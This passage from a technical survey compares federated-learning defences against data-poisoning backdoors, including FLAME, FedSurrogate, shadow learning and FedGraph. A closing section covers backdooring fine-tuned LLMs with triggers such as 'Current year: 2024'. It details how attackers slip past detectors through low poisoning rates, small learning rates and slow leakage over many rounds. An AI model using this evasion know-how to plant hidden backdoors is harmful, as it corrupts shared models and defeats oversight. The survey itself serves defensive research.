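The soft filter's false positives result almost entirely from its cut-off. If it flags five of ten clients and catches 95% of the 2.5 malicious ones, the other 2.6 it flags must be honest, which is 35% of all honest clients. A backdoor can also survive a filter with a high true positive rate. In the same row, the filter missed only one malicious update in twenty, but the backdoor still worked on nearly half of the triggered images.

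FedGrad cut the ASR of the basic edge-case attack from 71.4% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.0% to 8.0% on EMNIST. With FoolsGold, the ASR was 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% on EMNIST.

### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, start from the assumption that honest clients are the majority and send similar models. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of returned models.
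2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and works out for itself how many there are. The server sets the minimum group size to $n/2 + 1$ for $n$ clients, so there can be only one group, and drops everyone outside it.
3. It measures the length of every update, including those it has dropped, and takes the median, $S$. It shortens any longer update in the group to this length.
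4. It averages the remaining updates and adds random Gaussian noise to every weight of the new model.

The noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_p}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\varepsilon_p$ and $\delta$ are parameters from differential privacy, a technique that hides the influence of any single record on a result. (The parameter $\varepsilon_p$ has nothing to do with the malicious client fraction ε.)

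Nguyen and colleagues chose this form of clustering because attackers can fool methods with a fixed number of clusters. If some malicious clients send random models as decoys, K-means may put the decoys in one cluster and all other models, including the backdoored ones, in the other. A server that keeps only a dense majority of models treats each decoy as a separate outlier.

The last two steps are needed because the clustering is bound to miss some poisoned models. An attacker controls the direction and length of its update, so it can make the update as hard to distinguish from honest ones as it likes. The clustering only has to remove models that point far away from the rest, which would do the most damage. Clipping (the shortening in step 3) limits models that point in an ordinary direction but have been scaled up. A malicious model that resembles honest ones in both direction and length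 can push only weakly towards the backdoor, and the noise is meant to drown out that push. When attackers poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data, the clustering alone caught none of them, but the full method still prevented the backdoor.

Clustering and clipping also reduce the noise that the server needs to add. In a test on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone removed the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, where accuracy fell to 54.2%. After clustering, σ = 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping brought accuracy back to 100%. The formal argument for the noise level covers linear models, while the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

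In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 81.9% to zero when attackers trained their models to stay close to the shared model and then scaled them. The ASR fell from 93.8% to 3.2% for a trigger split among several clients, and from 42.8% to 4.0% for edge-case images. Accuracy in the edge-case test fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

When Nguyen and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 data more non-IID, FLAME stopped detecting the poisoned models, but the attack success rate (ASR) in the first of these attacks remained at zero, so clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor. These steps don't always succeed. In *FedGrad*'s edge-case tests, FLAME left the ASR at 71.4% on CIFAR-10, the same as without a defence, and at 97.0% on EMNIST.

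### False positives from the minimum group size

In Li and Dai's tests with ten clients per round and one attacker, FLAME flagged between 33.6% and 44.3% of honest clients when α was 0.2. The minimum size of FLAME's dense group explains both ends of that range. With ten clients, the group must have at least six members. If it has exactly six, the server drops four of the nine honest clients (44%) when the attacker is in the group and three (33%) when the attacker is outside it.

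*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test of FLAME, with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on four image datasets. The minimum group size is 11. If the server keeps a group of 11 honest clients, it drops the other five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%. The measured false positive rates were again close to the calculated rate, ranging from 31.4% to 32.0%.

FLAME thus seems to keep little more than the smallest group it allows, regardless of how many clients are honest. When Li and Dai made the clients' data more similar by raising α from 0.2 to 0.9, the false positive rate still stayed at about 44% whenever FLAME missed the attacker.

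A filter that drops four honest clients but keeps the attacker is worse than no filter, because the attacker's share of the average rises from a tenth to a sixth. For the lone patch attacker late in training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78.3% without a defence and 88.1% with FLAME.

Li and Dai also varied the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Honest clients used 0.05. FLAME and FoolsGold responded in opposite ways to the same attacker:

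| Attacker's learning rate | FLAME, true positive rate | FLAME, ASR | FoolsGold, true positive rate | FoolsGold, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 83.0% | 76.8% | 24.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 88.1% | 71.2% | 44.9% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 90.8% | 60.0% | 74.7% |
| 0.055 | 100% | 13.0% | 47.6% | 84.0% |

An attacker who trains gently sends an update close to the honest ones, which passes FLAME but which FoolsGold is more likely to flag. Training harder makes the update stand out, so FLAME is more likely to flag it and FoolsGold less likely. FoolsGold probably catches some lone attackers because their updates resemble those of honest clients.

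Pure cosine similarity ignores length, so it may seem odd that a smaller learning rate helps so much against FLAME. The formula in the FLAME paper suggests a reason. It compares the returned models, $w_t + \Delta_i$, rather than the updates, and the shared starting point $w_t$ is normally much longer than any update. To a good approximation,

$$1 - \cos(w_t + \Delta_i,\; w_t + \Delta_j) \approx \frac{\|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2}{2\|w_t\|^2}$$

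counting only the parts of the updates at right angles to $w_t$. Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary squared distance between the updates. If honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles, the squared distance between any two of them is 2. A very short malicious update is at a squared distance of only about 1 from each, so it belongs to the densest group wherever it points. The paper claims that scaling an update doesn't affect its cosine distances, but that is true only if the server compares updates instead of models.

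### Signs and selected layers

Two recent detectors look for a clearer signal in the same updates. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) introduces one of them, AlignIns, which compares the updates' overall directions and also checks whether the signs of each update's important parameters agree with those of the other updates. Signs can reveal changes that barely affect cosine similarity. If two updates agree on 900 of 1,000 weights and have opposite signs on the other 100, which are a tenth as large, their cosine similarity is 0.998 but their signs agree on only 90% of the weights.

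Diluting the poisoned data with clean data should weaken this signal more than it weakens the invariant aggregator's vote on every weight. Diluted poisoned data can easily reverse the sign of a weight's update only where the clean data's contribution is close to zero, which is less likely for weights that matter to the main task.

FedSurrogate, the detector of Abacha and colleagues, first decides which layers to compare. For each layer $\ell$ it computes the average cosine distance over all pairs of clients:

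$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

The server picks the five layers with the largest values and runs HDBSCAN only on those, again with a minimum cluster size of just over half the clients. As with the last-layer detectors, the aim is to leave out irrelevant variation.

It then tries to correct FLAME's false positives. A score much like that of FedGrad's soft filter, averaged over rounds, moves extreme clients out of the trusted group and returns some suspects to it. Only suspects at or below the median suspect score can return. If HDBSCAN keeps 11 of 20 clients, there are nine suspects, and this rule returns at most five of them unless scores tie. With four attackers, that is exactly the number of honest suspects. (The text describes a high score as a sign of honesty, whereas the rule rescues clients with low scores. The rule fits FedGrad's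 usage, but the two papers define the gradient with opposite signs, so an implementer would have to check the code.)

Finally, the server replaces the five selected layers of each client it still flags as malicious with those of the most similar trusted client. It gives the result a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for rescued clients and 1 for trusted ones. To keep what the flagged client has learned about the main task, the server does this instead of discarding the client.

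Abacha and colleagues compared the detectors with 20 clients, ε = 20%, ρ = 30% and α = 0.5. Malicious clients made five passes over their data and honest ones made two. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The first four columns of figures are for a red-square trigger on non-IID data. The next two give the ASR for the Neurotoxin attack on the same data and for the red square on IID data.

| Defence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | ASR | ASR, Neurotoxin | ASR, IID data |
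|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

All five detectors stopped the red-square attack when the data were IID, but their results differed when the data were non-IID. AlignIns flagged a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones, and FedGrad stopped the attack only by flagging most of the honest clients too. Against Neurotoxin, FedGrad flagged 1% of malicious clients and 98% of honest ones. Any detector that has to pick the honest group runs this risk, because a wrong choice leaves the server with almost nothing but malicious updates.

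FoolsGold is designed to work best when honest clients differ, but it stopped the red-square attack only when their data were alike. The mixture formula may explain both results. With IID data, malicious updates can still be the most alike if the backdoor gradient they share is large compared with the sampling noise. With non-IID data, the attackers' clean samples differ, which makes their updates less alike. At ρ = 0.3, two malicious updates have a cosine similarity of only 0.16 if their clean gradients are at right angles, and any two honest clients with overlapping classes could exceed that.

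Nguyen and colleagues, however, found what the design assumption predicts. Under FoolsGold, the attack success rate was 100% on IID images and zero on Reddit posts, where each client's text comes from a different user. The attackers in this study constrained their models to stay close to the shared one, which may have removed the extra similarity that the red-square attackers had.

AlignIns did much better on CIFAR-100, catching every red-square attacker with a false positive rate of 6.2%. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates are more diverse with 100 classes, which makes a tight malicious group easier to isolate. Honest updates may instead be less spread out in any one direction, which would also make an attack easier to see. In the idealised case where class gradients are at right angles, α = 0.5 for each class gives an honest variance along each class direction of 0.015 with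 ten classes but only 0.0002 with a hundred.

FedSurrogate has the best overall record in the comparison, but its inventors produced these figures. Their results contradict their claim that it has the lowest false positive rate in every setting. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FedSurrogate flagged 7.9% of honest clients and FoolsGold flagged 1.0%, while both caught about 99% or more of the malicious ones.

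They also tested attackers who knew how FedSurrogate works. One group trained its poisoned models to match a clean model's direction layer by layer, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.3%. An attack that poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the false positive rate to 16.4%, but its ASR was only 1.1%. The defence failed when more clients were malicious. The ASR was below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

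All of these tests kept ρ at 30%, and FedSurrogate's choice of layers probably depends on that value. With four attackers among 20 clients, 64 of the 190 client pairs contain one attacker and one honest client. If the poisoned and clean gradients in a layer have equal length and are at right angles, the attack adds about 0.027 to the layer's average distance at ρ = 30%, but only 0.002 at ρ = 10%. Differences between non-IID clients could easily exceed 0.002, and the server would then select the layers in which honest clients' gradients differ.

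## Experiments that vary the poisoned share and the length of training

An attacker who poisons less data is harder to detect but has less effect on the shared model in each round. Only a few experiments vary the poisoned share, ρ, and most of those measure only the final attack success rate (ASR), which doesn't separate the two effects. Small contributions can also add up over many rounds. In the longest experiment, which ran for 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious, the backdoor eventually got past every existing defence the researchers tried.

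### The most effective amount of poison

In an earlier example, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server removed the 30 clients furthest from the honest mean along the attack's direction. That example also roughly indicates how much poison works best for an attacker. The table shows how far the average update moves towards the backdoor in one training step, as a fraction of $b-c$.

| Poisoned data rate ρ | Malicious clients removed | Shift without a filter | Shift with the filter |
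|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.010 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.020 | 0.0061 |
| 0.15 | 63% | 0.030 | 0.0069 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 0.040 | 0.0053 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 0.060 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.100 | nearly 0 |

Without a filter, every extra poisoned sample strengthens the attack. With the filter, the attack is strongest when ρ is about 15%. At lower rates many malicious clients pass but push weakly, and at higher rates the filter removes nearly all of them. (The last column is smaller than the removal rates suggest because the malicious clients that pass tend to be those whose clean data happen to pull the other way.)

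The filter therefore limits the attack even at poisoning rates where it misses more than half of the malicious clients. They can achieve a shift of at most 0.007, compared with 0.1 for an unfiltered attack that poisons half of its data.

Lin and colleagues found a similar rise and fall while testing their detector, Federated Layer Detection (FLD). For each layer of the network, the server gives every client an outlier score that compares how closely the client's weights connect to their nearest neighbours with how closely those neighbours connect to theirs. It then finds the median score and the scores' median distance from it. A layer counts as anomalous for a client whose score is more than three times that distance from the median, and the server drops clients for whom at least half of the layers are anomalous. Because FLD scores layers separately, small layers count as much as large ones,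 which would dominate if all the weights were compared as a single long vector.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, malicious clients poisoned 10 of every 64 samples, or about 16%. The paper's appendix lists this figure as the share of malicious clients, but 64 is the batch size and only ten clients took part in each round. FLD cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.7% to zero when two of the ten clients attacked over several rounds, and from 76.0% to 7.1% when the attack used edge-case images.

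To test whether layers needed to be scored separately, Lin and colleagues also joined each client's layers into one vector, applied the same outlier rule and varied ρ. With this simplified version, the ASR first rose and then fell as ρ increased. They attribute the rise to the model learning the backdoor faster and the fall to the backdoor becoming easier to detect.

The fall is hard to explain in any other way, since heavier poisoning would normally strengthen an attack. The rise is more ambiguous, because whether the filter missed every attacker at low rates, or caught a steady share of them while the others became more effective, can't be determined from the ASR alone.

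### Other tests at low rates

*Defending the Edge* (2025) describes FeRA, a defence that looks for anomalies in the models' representations. The paper includes a test with the Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10, with ρ between 10% and 50%.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, used one poisoning rate for each type of data, 20% for images and 5% for text, but they measured both detection and ASR. Like CrowdGuard, their detector tests how the returned models behave. The server runs the tests itself, using a small set of clean data reserved for this.

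The server feeds 100 inputs from each class into every model and measures the cosine distance between the outputs for each pair of inputs. With ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances per model, which show which inputs the model treats as alike. The server compares two models by correlating their lists of distances.

The server then computes a local outlier factor for each client, which compares the density of models around the client with the density around its neighbours. The factor is close to 1 for a client inside a dense group and higher for one outside it. The server drops clients with a factor above 1.5 and repeats the calculation without them, because a malicious client with malicious neighbours may not look isolated until those neighbours are gone. If some of the remaining clients still lie far from the others, the server lowers the threshold.

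The next table combines these results with the earlier ones for FLAME and CrowdGuard. A dash means the test has no figure for that measure.

| Defence | Poisoned data rate ρ | True positive rate | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5–20% | 0% | no working backdoor |
| CrowdGuard | 10–90% | 100% | – |
| FeRA | 10–40% | – | 1.16–1.47% |
| FeRA | 50% | – | 0.94% |
| FLD without layer scoring | varied | – | rises, then falls |
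| Runtime detector, images | 20% | 97–100% | 0.2–2.6% |
| Runtime detector, text | 5% | 100% | 1.6–4.9% |

The test by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to separating a backdoor's stealth from its strength. The poisoned models evaded FLAME's clustering, but their effect on the global model was weak enough for clipping and noise to suppress. In the CrowdGuard test, malicious models trained with a poisoned share of 10% still learned the backdoor and were still detected.

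The FeRA results can't settle the matter, because the backdoor hardly worked at any poisoning rate. The model's accuracy was about 90%. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.1% of images receive the attacker's label by ordinary error, and an ASR of 1.16% to 1.47% is barely above that. According to the paper, detection is easier at 50% poisoning because heavy poisoning makes the anomalies more pronounced, but the drop to 0.94% is only about 30 images in 10,000. A low ASR at 10% could mean that FeRA caught the attackers or that their attack was too weak to have much effect.

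The runtime detector was tested with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. Attack success rates were measured with 40% of the clients malicious and poisoning their data in every round once the attack began. Detection rates were measured on attacks in a single round. On IID data the detector caught every malicious client, with a false positive rate of 1.4% averaged over the five datasets. On non-IID data it missed 3% of the malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and none on the other datasets. In the image tasks, malicious clients trained for ten passes over their data and honest clients for five, which probably made the malicious clients easier to detect.

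Zhang, Xue and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about their detector can look like an honest client only by poisoning less data or using fewer clients, and that the backdoor then has a negligible effect on the shared model. Mi and colleagues make a similar argument about attackers who scale their updates less.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues' own figures for plain averaging show that a low poisoning rate can still produce a strong backdoor. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, malicious clients added the word "Hoo" to 5% of their samples. With no defence and 40% of the clients malicious, the ASR was 64.7% on IID data and 85.1% on non-IID data. The detector stopped this attack, reducing the ASR to 4.9% and 1.6% respectively. But they did not test whether a lower rate would escape detection and still produce a working backdoor.

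### How a weak attack accumulates

The dilemma also depends on how long training lasts, because an attack with a negligible effect after ten rounds can still succeed after a thousand. The runtime detector's image tests covered only 20 rounds, with the attack starting at round 10. Lin and colleagues tested different numbers of malicious clients over ten rounds of attack.

Suppose, as in the earlier toy model, that an update made entirely of poison covers a tenth of the remaining distance to a complete backdoor, and that clean data don't undo it. At ρ = 10%, the filter in the first table lets through a shift of 0.0061, so each round covers about 0.06% of the remaining distance. The model is 6% of the way to the backdoor after 100 rounds, 45% after 1,000 and almost all the way after 12,000. At ρ = 30%, the model still gets about halfway after 12,000 rounds, even though the filter removes 98%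 of malicious clients.

A filter may remove most of the poison in any one round, but it rarely removes all of it, so the backdoor still develops, though more slowly than the main task. Wang, Hayase and colleagues call this process *backdoor leakage*. It matters most when a server has to keep training because its clients' data change over time.

A leak may also speed up over time, because the poisoned gradient shrinks as the shared model learns the backdoor, making it harder for a gradient filter to detect. But the leak can stall before the model fully learns the backdoor if clean data counteract the trigger.

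To measure leakage, Wang, Hayase and colleagues trained a digit classifier on EMNIST with 50 clients per round and the client data described earlier, where ρ was about 9%. The ten backdoored images on each malicious client were 7s with a 5 × 5 pixel black square in the corner, labelled as 1s. The attacker controlled the full fraction ε of the clients in every round, which is harder for the server than random selection.

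With ε = 3%, the attack success rate (ASR) approached 100% over 12,000 rounds under every existing defence, including Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME, norm clipping, added noise, and two versions of SPECTRE, one that filters gradients and one that filters representations. The ASR rose most slowly under the version that filters representations.

The same happened on three other datasets with ε = 3%. The ASR under the existing defences eventually reached about 100% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Malicious clients again had ten backdoored images each, but each client in the Tiny ImageNet test held 1,000 images, so ρ was only about 1%. Across all the clients' data in that test, about three images in 10,000 were backdoored.

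Shorter training with more malicious clients gave similar results. After 1,200 rounds on EMNIST, the attack success rate with SPECTRE on gradients was 99.5% at ε = 15% and 100% at 25%, 35% and 45%. With FLAME, it was 100% at all four values. SPECTRE failed even though it received gradients averaged only over samples with the target label, which dilute the signal much less than the whole update does.

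Wang, Hayase and colleagues report the ASR for these defences but not the share of malicious clients that each filter removed. The final ASR could be near 100% whether a filter missed a few malicious clients in every round or almost all of them. They also chose the settings for the competing defences, including a small amount of noise for FLAME. Their results are therefore strong evidence that these defences can fail in long training, but weaker evidence about why each one failed.

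### Two models and early stopping

If a backdoor takes longer to learn than the main task, the server can stop training before the backdoor develops. On EMNIST with 3% malicious clients (ε = 3%), the model reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With ε = 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. Early stopping therefore works only when there are few malicious clients relative to the difficulty of the main task.

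Wang, Hayase and colleagues combine early stopping with a filter that first reduces the number of malicious clients. The filter only has to remove enough of them that the model learns the backdoor more slowly than the main task. Their Theorem 1 gives a guarantee for the filtering stage.

The analysis of the second stage adapts an existing theorem about two-layer networks trained on partly mislabelled data. The theorem assumes that the images form tight clusters, with gaps between them larger than the change the trigger makes to an image. If the corrupted share of the data is at most $1/(4(L-1))$ for $L$ classes, or 2.8% for ten classes, a network that stops training after a set number of steps gives triggered images their correct label with high probability. The theorem supports the idea but does not cover the networks in the experiments, which have more than two layers.

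Early stopping has an obvious cost. A model that stops training can't adapt when the clients' data change. *Shadow learning*, their full method, avoids this by training two models:

1. In every round, the server trains a backbone model on updates from all clients, including malicious ones. This model learns the backdoor.
2. When the backbone's accuracy on the target label has settled, the server fits the SPECTRE filter to the clients' average representations for that label.
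3. The server then trains a shadow model from random weights, using only the clients that pass the filter.
4. It stops when the shadow model's accuracy on the target label settles. In judging this, it ignores the clients with the lowest accuracy, which are likely to be malicious because a model without the backdoor gets their relabelled images wrong.
5. If the backbone's accuracy on the target label later changes by more than 2%, the server discards the shadow model and prepares a new one.

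At test time, the backbone, which keeps learning from every client, classifies each image first. If it predicts any label other than the target label, the server accepts the prediction, because the backdoor can only produce the target label. The server uses the shadow model only for images that the backbone assigns to the target label. For example, if the backbone classifies a 7 with a black square as a 1, the image goes to the shadow model, which has not learned the backdoor and should classify it as a 7.

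The method worked far better than filtering alone. On EMNIST, the attack success rate was 0.7% at ε = 15%, 1.0% at 25%, 3.1% at 35% and 5.0% at 45%, with main-task accuracy above 99.5%. The table compares the method with the two versions of SPECTRE on all four datasets. The number of images each client held determines the values of ρ.

| Dataset | ρ | SPECTRE on gradients, ε = 15% | SPECTRE on representations, ε = 15% | Shadow learning, ε = 15% | Shadow learning, ε = 45% |
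|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 1.4% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 84.2% | 79.8% | 7.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 7.2% | 15.2% |

The attack success rate (ASR) under shadow learning was higher on the three harder datasets. Wang, Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the main task taking longer to learn, which gives the shadow model more time to pick up the backdoor before its training stops. The datasets also differ in ρ, number of classes and images per client, so the table can't isolate the effect of ρ.

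In the 12,000-round tests with ε = 3%, the attack success rate under shadow learning was 0.1% on EMNIST, 0.9% on CIFAR-10, 2.7% on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet. At that ε, the server could avoid most of the leakage on EMNIST with early stopping alone, provided the data never changed. The filter and the second model become important when more clients are malicious or when the data drift.

If the target label is unknown, the server can train a shadow model for each candidate label and keep those whose filters separate suspected malicious clients most clearly from the rest. In tests on EMNIST with ε = 30%, the server always identified the true target when it could rule out at least one of the ten digits, and the average attack success rate was close to zero. With all ten digits as candidates, it sometimes chose the wrong target and the attack success rate rose.

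### Diluting what the server inspects

None of these experiments varied the number of clean images on a malicious client while keeping everything else the same. But Wang, Hayase and colleagues changed how much clean data entered the averages that the filter inspects. The standard version averages only target-label samples, and on a malicious client with IID data, half of those are backdoored. A client-level version averages all of a client's samples, which cuts the backdoored share to about 9%.

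The malicious clients train on the same data in both versions, so the attack starts out equally strong and only its visibility to the filter changes. The table gives the ASR for three ways of dividing EMNIST among clients. The first figure in each cell is for ε = 15% and the second is for ε = 45%.

| Clients' data | Average over the target label | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 0.7%, 5.0% | 2.2%, 13.4% |
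| Each client holds one writer's digits | 3.1%, 11.1% | 57.2%, 73.6% |
| Each client holds four random digits | 3.3%, 13.1% | 67.6%, 98.3% |

On IID data, averaging over all samples roughly tripled the ASR but left it fairly low. When each client held one writer's digits, averaging this way raised the ASR at ε = 15% from 3.1% to 57.2%. This fits the earlier geometric argument about dilution and non-IID data, but dilution doesn't explain all of the increase. An average over every digit also depends on which digits a client has, which adds variation that an average over a single digit avoids.

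A further test changed the clients' data gradually from IID to four random digits each, with the filter using averages over all samples. Wang, Hayase and colleagues set aside a growing fraction of the training images to distribute unevenly. (The paper's definition has the scale the wrong way round, but the results at its two ends match those for IID data and for four digits per client at ε = 15%.)

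| Share of images distributed unevenly | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 25.1% |
| 80% | 48.2% |
| 100% | 67.6% |

Every malicious client had ten backdoored images throughout, so the poisoned data rate ρ stayed at about 9%. A filter that copes with this rate on IID data can therefore fail on non-IID data with the same ρ, and a single "safe" value of ρ for a detector means little without a description of the clients.

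Wang, Hayase and colleagues also had clients send the representation of each target-label sample separately, so that the filter could remove individual images. With one writer's digits per client, the ASR was 1.1% at ε = 15% and 5.3% at ε = 45%, respectively about a third and a half of the ASR when clients sent label averages. Clean images could no longer hide backdoored ones in an average, but this method revealed more of each client's private data to the server.

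Attackers who also optimise to resemble honest clients are generally harder to detect, although shadow learning kept the attack success rate of one such attack on IID EMNIST to about 7% or less.

### When the clients' data change

Drift is the main reason to train for so long, so Wang, Hayase and colleagues also changed the data during training. For the first 400 rounds, each client had ten images of every digit. After that, each client had only one image of each digit from 2 to 5 and ten of each of the others. With ε = 15%, shadow learning had an accuracy of 99.7% and an ASR of 1.0% in the second phase.

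Two simpler methods did worse. One used the shadow model for every prediction. That model started from random weights in the second phase, so it had too few examples of the digits 2 to 5 to learn them well. The other trained a single model from scratch every 400 rounds and filtered its clients with SPECTRE in every round. Wang, Hayase and colleagues conclude that the filter works better when the server waits for the backbone to converge first.

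Another test made clean examples of the target digit scarce. Honest clients kept one image each of the digits 0 and 1, while malicious clients kept all ten of their backdoored images labelled 1. If 15% of clients are malicious, 64% of the images labelled 1 are backdoored. Shadow learning was less effective here because the model takes longer to learn the genuine 1s, which leaves more time to learn the backdoor. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced the ASR substantially for a small loss of accuracy. Early stopping therefore depends on honest clients having enough clean examples of the target label.

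## Experiments in federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations that want a language model for their own documents usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples of the task. Hospitals or banks that can't pool their documents can fine-tune a shared model by federated learning. They usually exchange small add-ons made by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) rather than the whole model, which has billions of weights.

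### Small adapters, long lists

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones:

$$W = W_0 + \kappa BA$$

Here κ is a fixed scaling factor. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has 6.7 billion weights, a typical $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, together they have 262,144 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Adapting two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers therefore means training 16,777,216 weights, 0.25% of the model's total. Clients train only $A$ and $B$ and send them to the server, which averages them like any other weights. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original.

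*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters of exactly this size and argues that such long updates make it hard to tell malicious clients from honest ones by distance. The number of dimensions alone doesn't prevent detection, because two unrelated random directions in 16.8 million dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0002 of zero, so even faint agreement between two clients would show. But a distance adds up differences from every cause, and honest clients' texts differ in subject, style and length. Discounting such differences, as robust whitening does, requires an estimate of which ones are normal. Ten updates vary along at most nine directions, which is far too few to estimate this.

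Different values of $A$ and $B$ can also describe the same model. For example, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the products $BA$ when testing a detector based on directions. The problem is smaller when a server gives every client the same $A$ and $B$ at the start of each round.

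### A graph of similar clients

Like FoolsGold, FedGraph assumes that malicious updates are too similar to each other. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and draws an edge between two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client's place in this graph with three numbers. *Degree* is the number of edges the client has. *Betweenness* measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others. *Closeness* is higher the shorter the client's own paths to the others are.
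3. It runs HDBSCAN on these triples, with a minimum group size of just over half the clients, and drops everyone outside the group.
4. It averages the remaining updates.

Chen and colleagues report the triples from two rounds, each with four malicious and six honest clients. In one round, the malicious clients all have edges to each other and the honest clients have none, so every honest triple is (0, 0, 0). In the other, the honest clients also all have edges to each other, with five edges each. In both rounds, the six honest triples are nearly identical and form the group, which leaves out the four malicious clients.

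The clustering rule is the same as FLAME's, but it clusters the triples instead of the updates. Honest updates that point in all directions are far apart, but clients whose updates resemble no one else's all get the same triple. The server can therefore look for a dense honest majority even when the malicious updates are the ones that agree. The second round also shows that honest updates can agree closely, contrary to the paper's general description of them as dispersed.

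Betweenness is zero for every client in both rounds. Even so, leaving it out lowered the average true positive rate from 95.5% to 84.5%, more than leaving out either of the other measures. It presumably helps in rounds where some client connects two groups that otherwise have no edges between them.

### How FedGraph compared with other detectors

The experiments used LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ten clients fine-tuned each model, and all ten took part in every round. Up to four clients were malicious. They poisoned half their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. Training lasted 20 rounds according to the main text and 10 according to the appendix.

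In the negative-sentiment task, the backdoored model answers a harmless request with an insult when the trigger appears. Five attacks used different triggers, such as the word "BadMagic" at a random position or, in the Sleeper attack, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start. The table gives averages over the five attacks on LLaMA.

| Defence | True positive rate | False positive rate | ASR |
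|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.1% |
| FLAME | 15.9% | 49.5% | 73.8% |
| FreqFed | 23.3% | 51.7% | 72.5% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0% |

(The true positive rate for FLAME is the paper's printed average. Its five results average 19.0%.)

FreqFed applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of weights as a sum of waves, and keeps only the low-frequency waves. It then clusters the results with HDBSCAN and averages the updates in the largest cluster. The full transform preserves distances, so keeping only the low frequencies amounts to projecting every update onto a fixed set of directions chosen without looking at the updates. The benefit depends on whether the backdoor lies in those directions.

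FLAME and FreqFed did worse on average than no defence, and the minimum group size explains much of this. Judging by its five results, FLAME removed an average of about 0.8 of the four malicious clients and 3.0 of the six honest ones per round. FreqFed removed 0.9 and 3.1. Both totals are close to four, so the server seems to have kept little more than the smallest group allowed, as in Li and Dai's tests of FLAME. That group probably formed around the four similar attackers, with two or three honest clients added to reach the minimum size. The removals raised the malicious share of the average from 40% to just over 50%.

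FLAME's clipping and noise didn't make up for the bad choice of clients. When Chen and colleagues tested the noise separately, the attack success rate was still between 47% and 87%. Much stronger noise removed the backdoor entirely but reduced the model's answers to gibberish.

The FedGraph paper also tests HDBSCAN on PCA-reduced updates, which leaves an attack success rate of 25% to 78%, depending on the attack. It suggests that PCA discards structure the detector needs, but the clustering rule may be more to blame. Four coordinated attackers who poison half of their data should produce a lot of variance, so PCA ought to keep the direction that separates them from the other clients. A rule that trusts a dense majority could still trust the wrong cluster. RFLBAT, which also uses PCA but distrusts the more uniform cluster, might have done better. The comparison leaves out both RFLBAT and FoolsGold,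 the earlier detectors whose assumptions are closest to FedGraph's.

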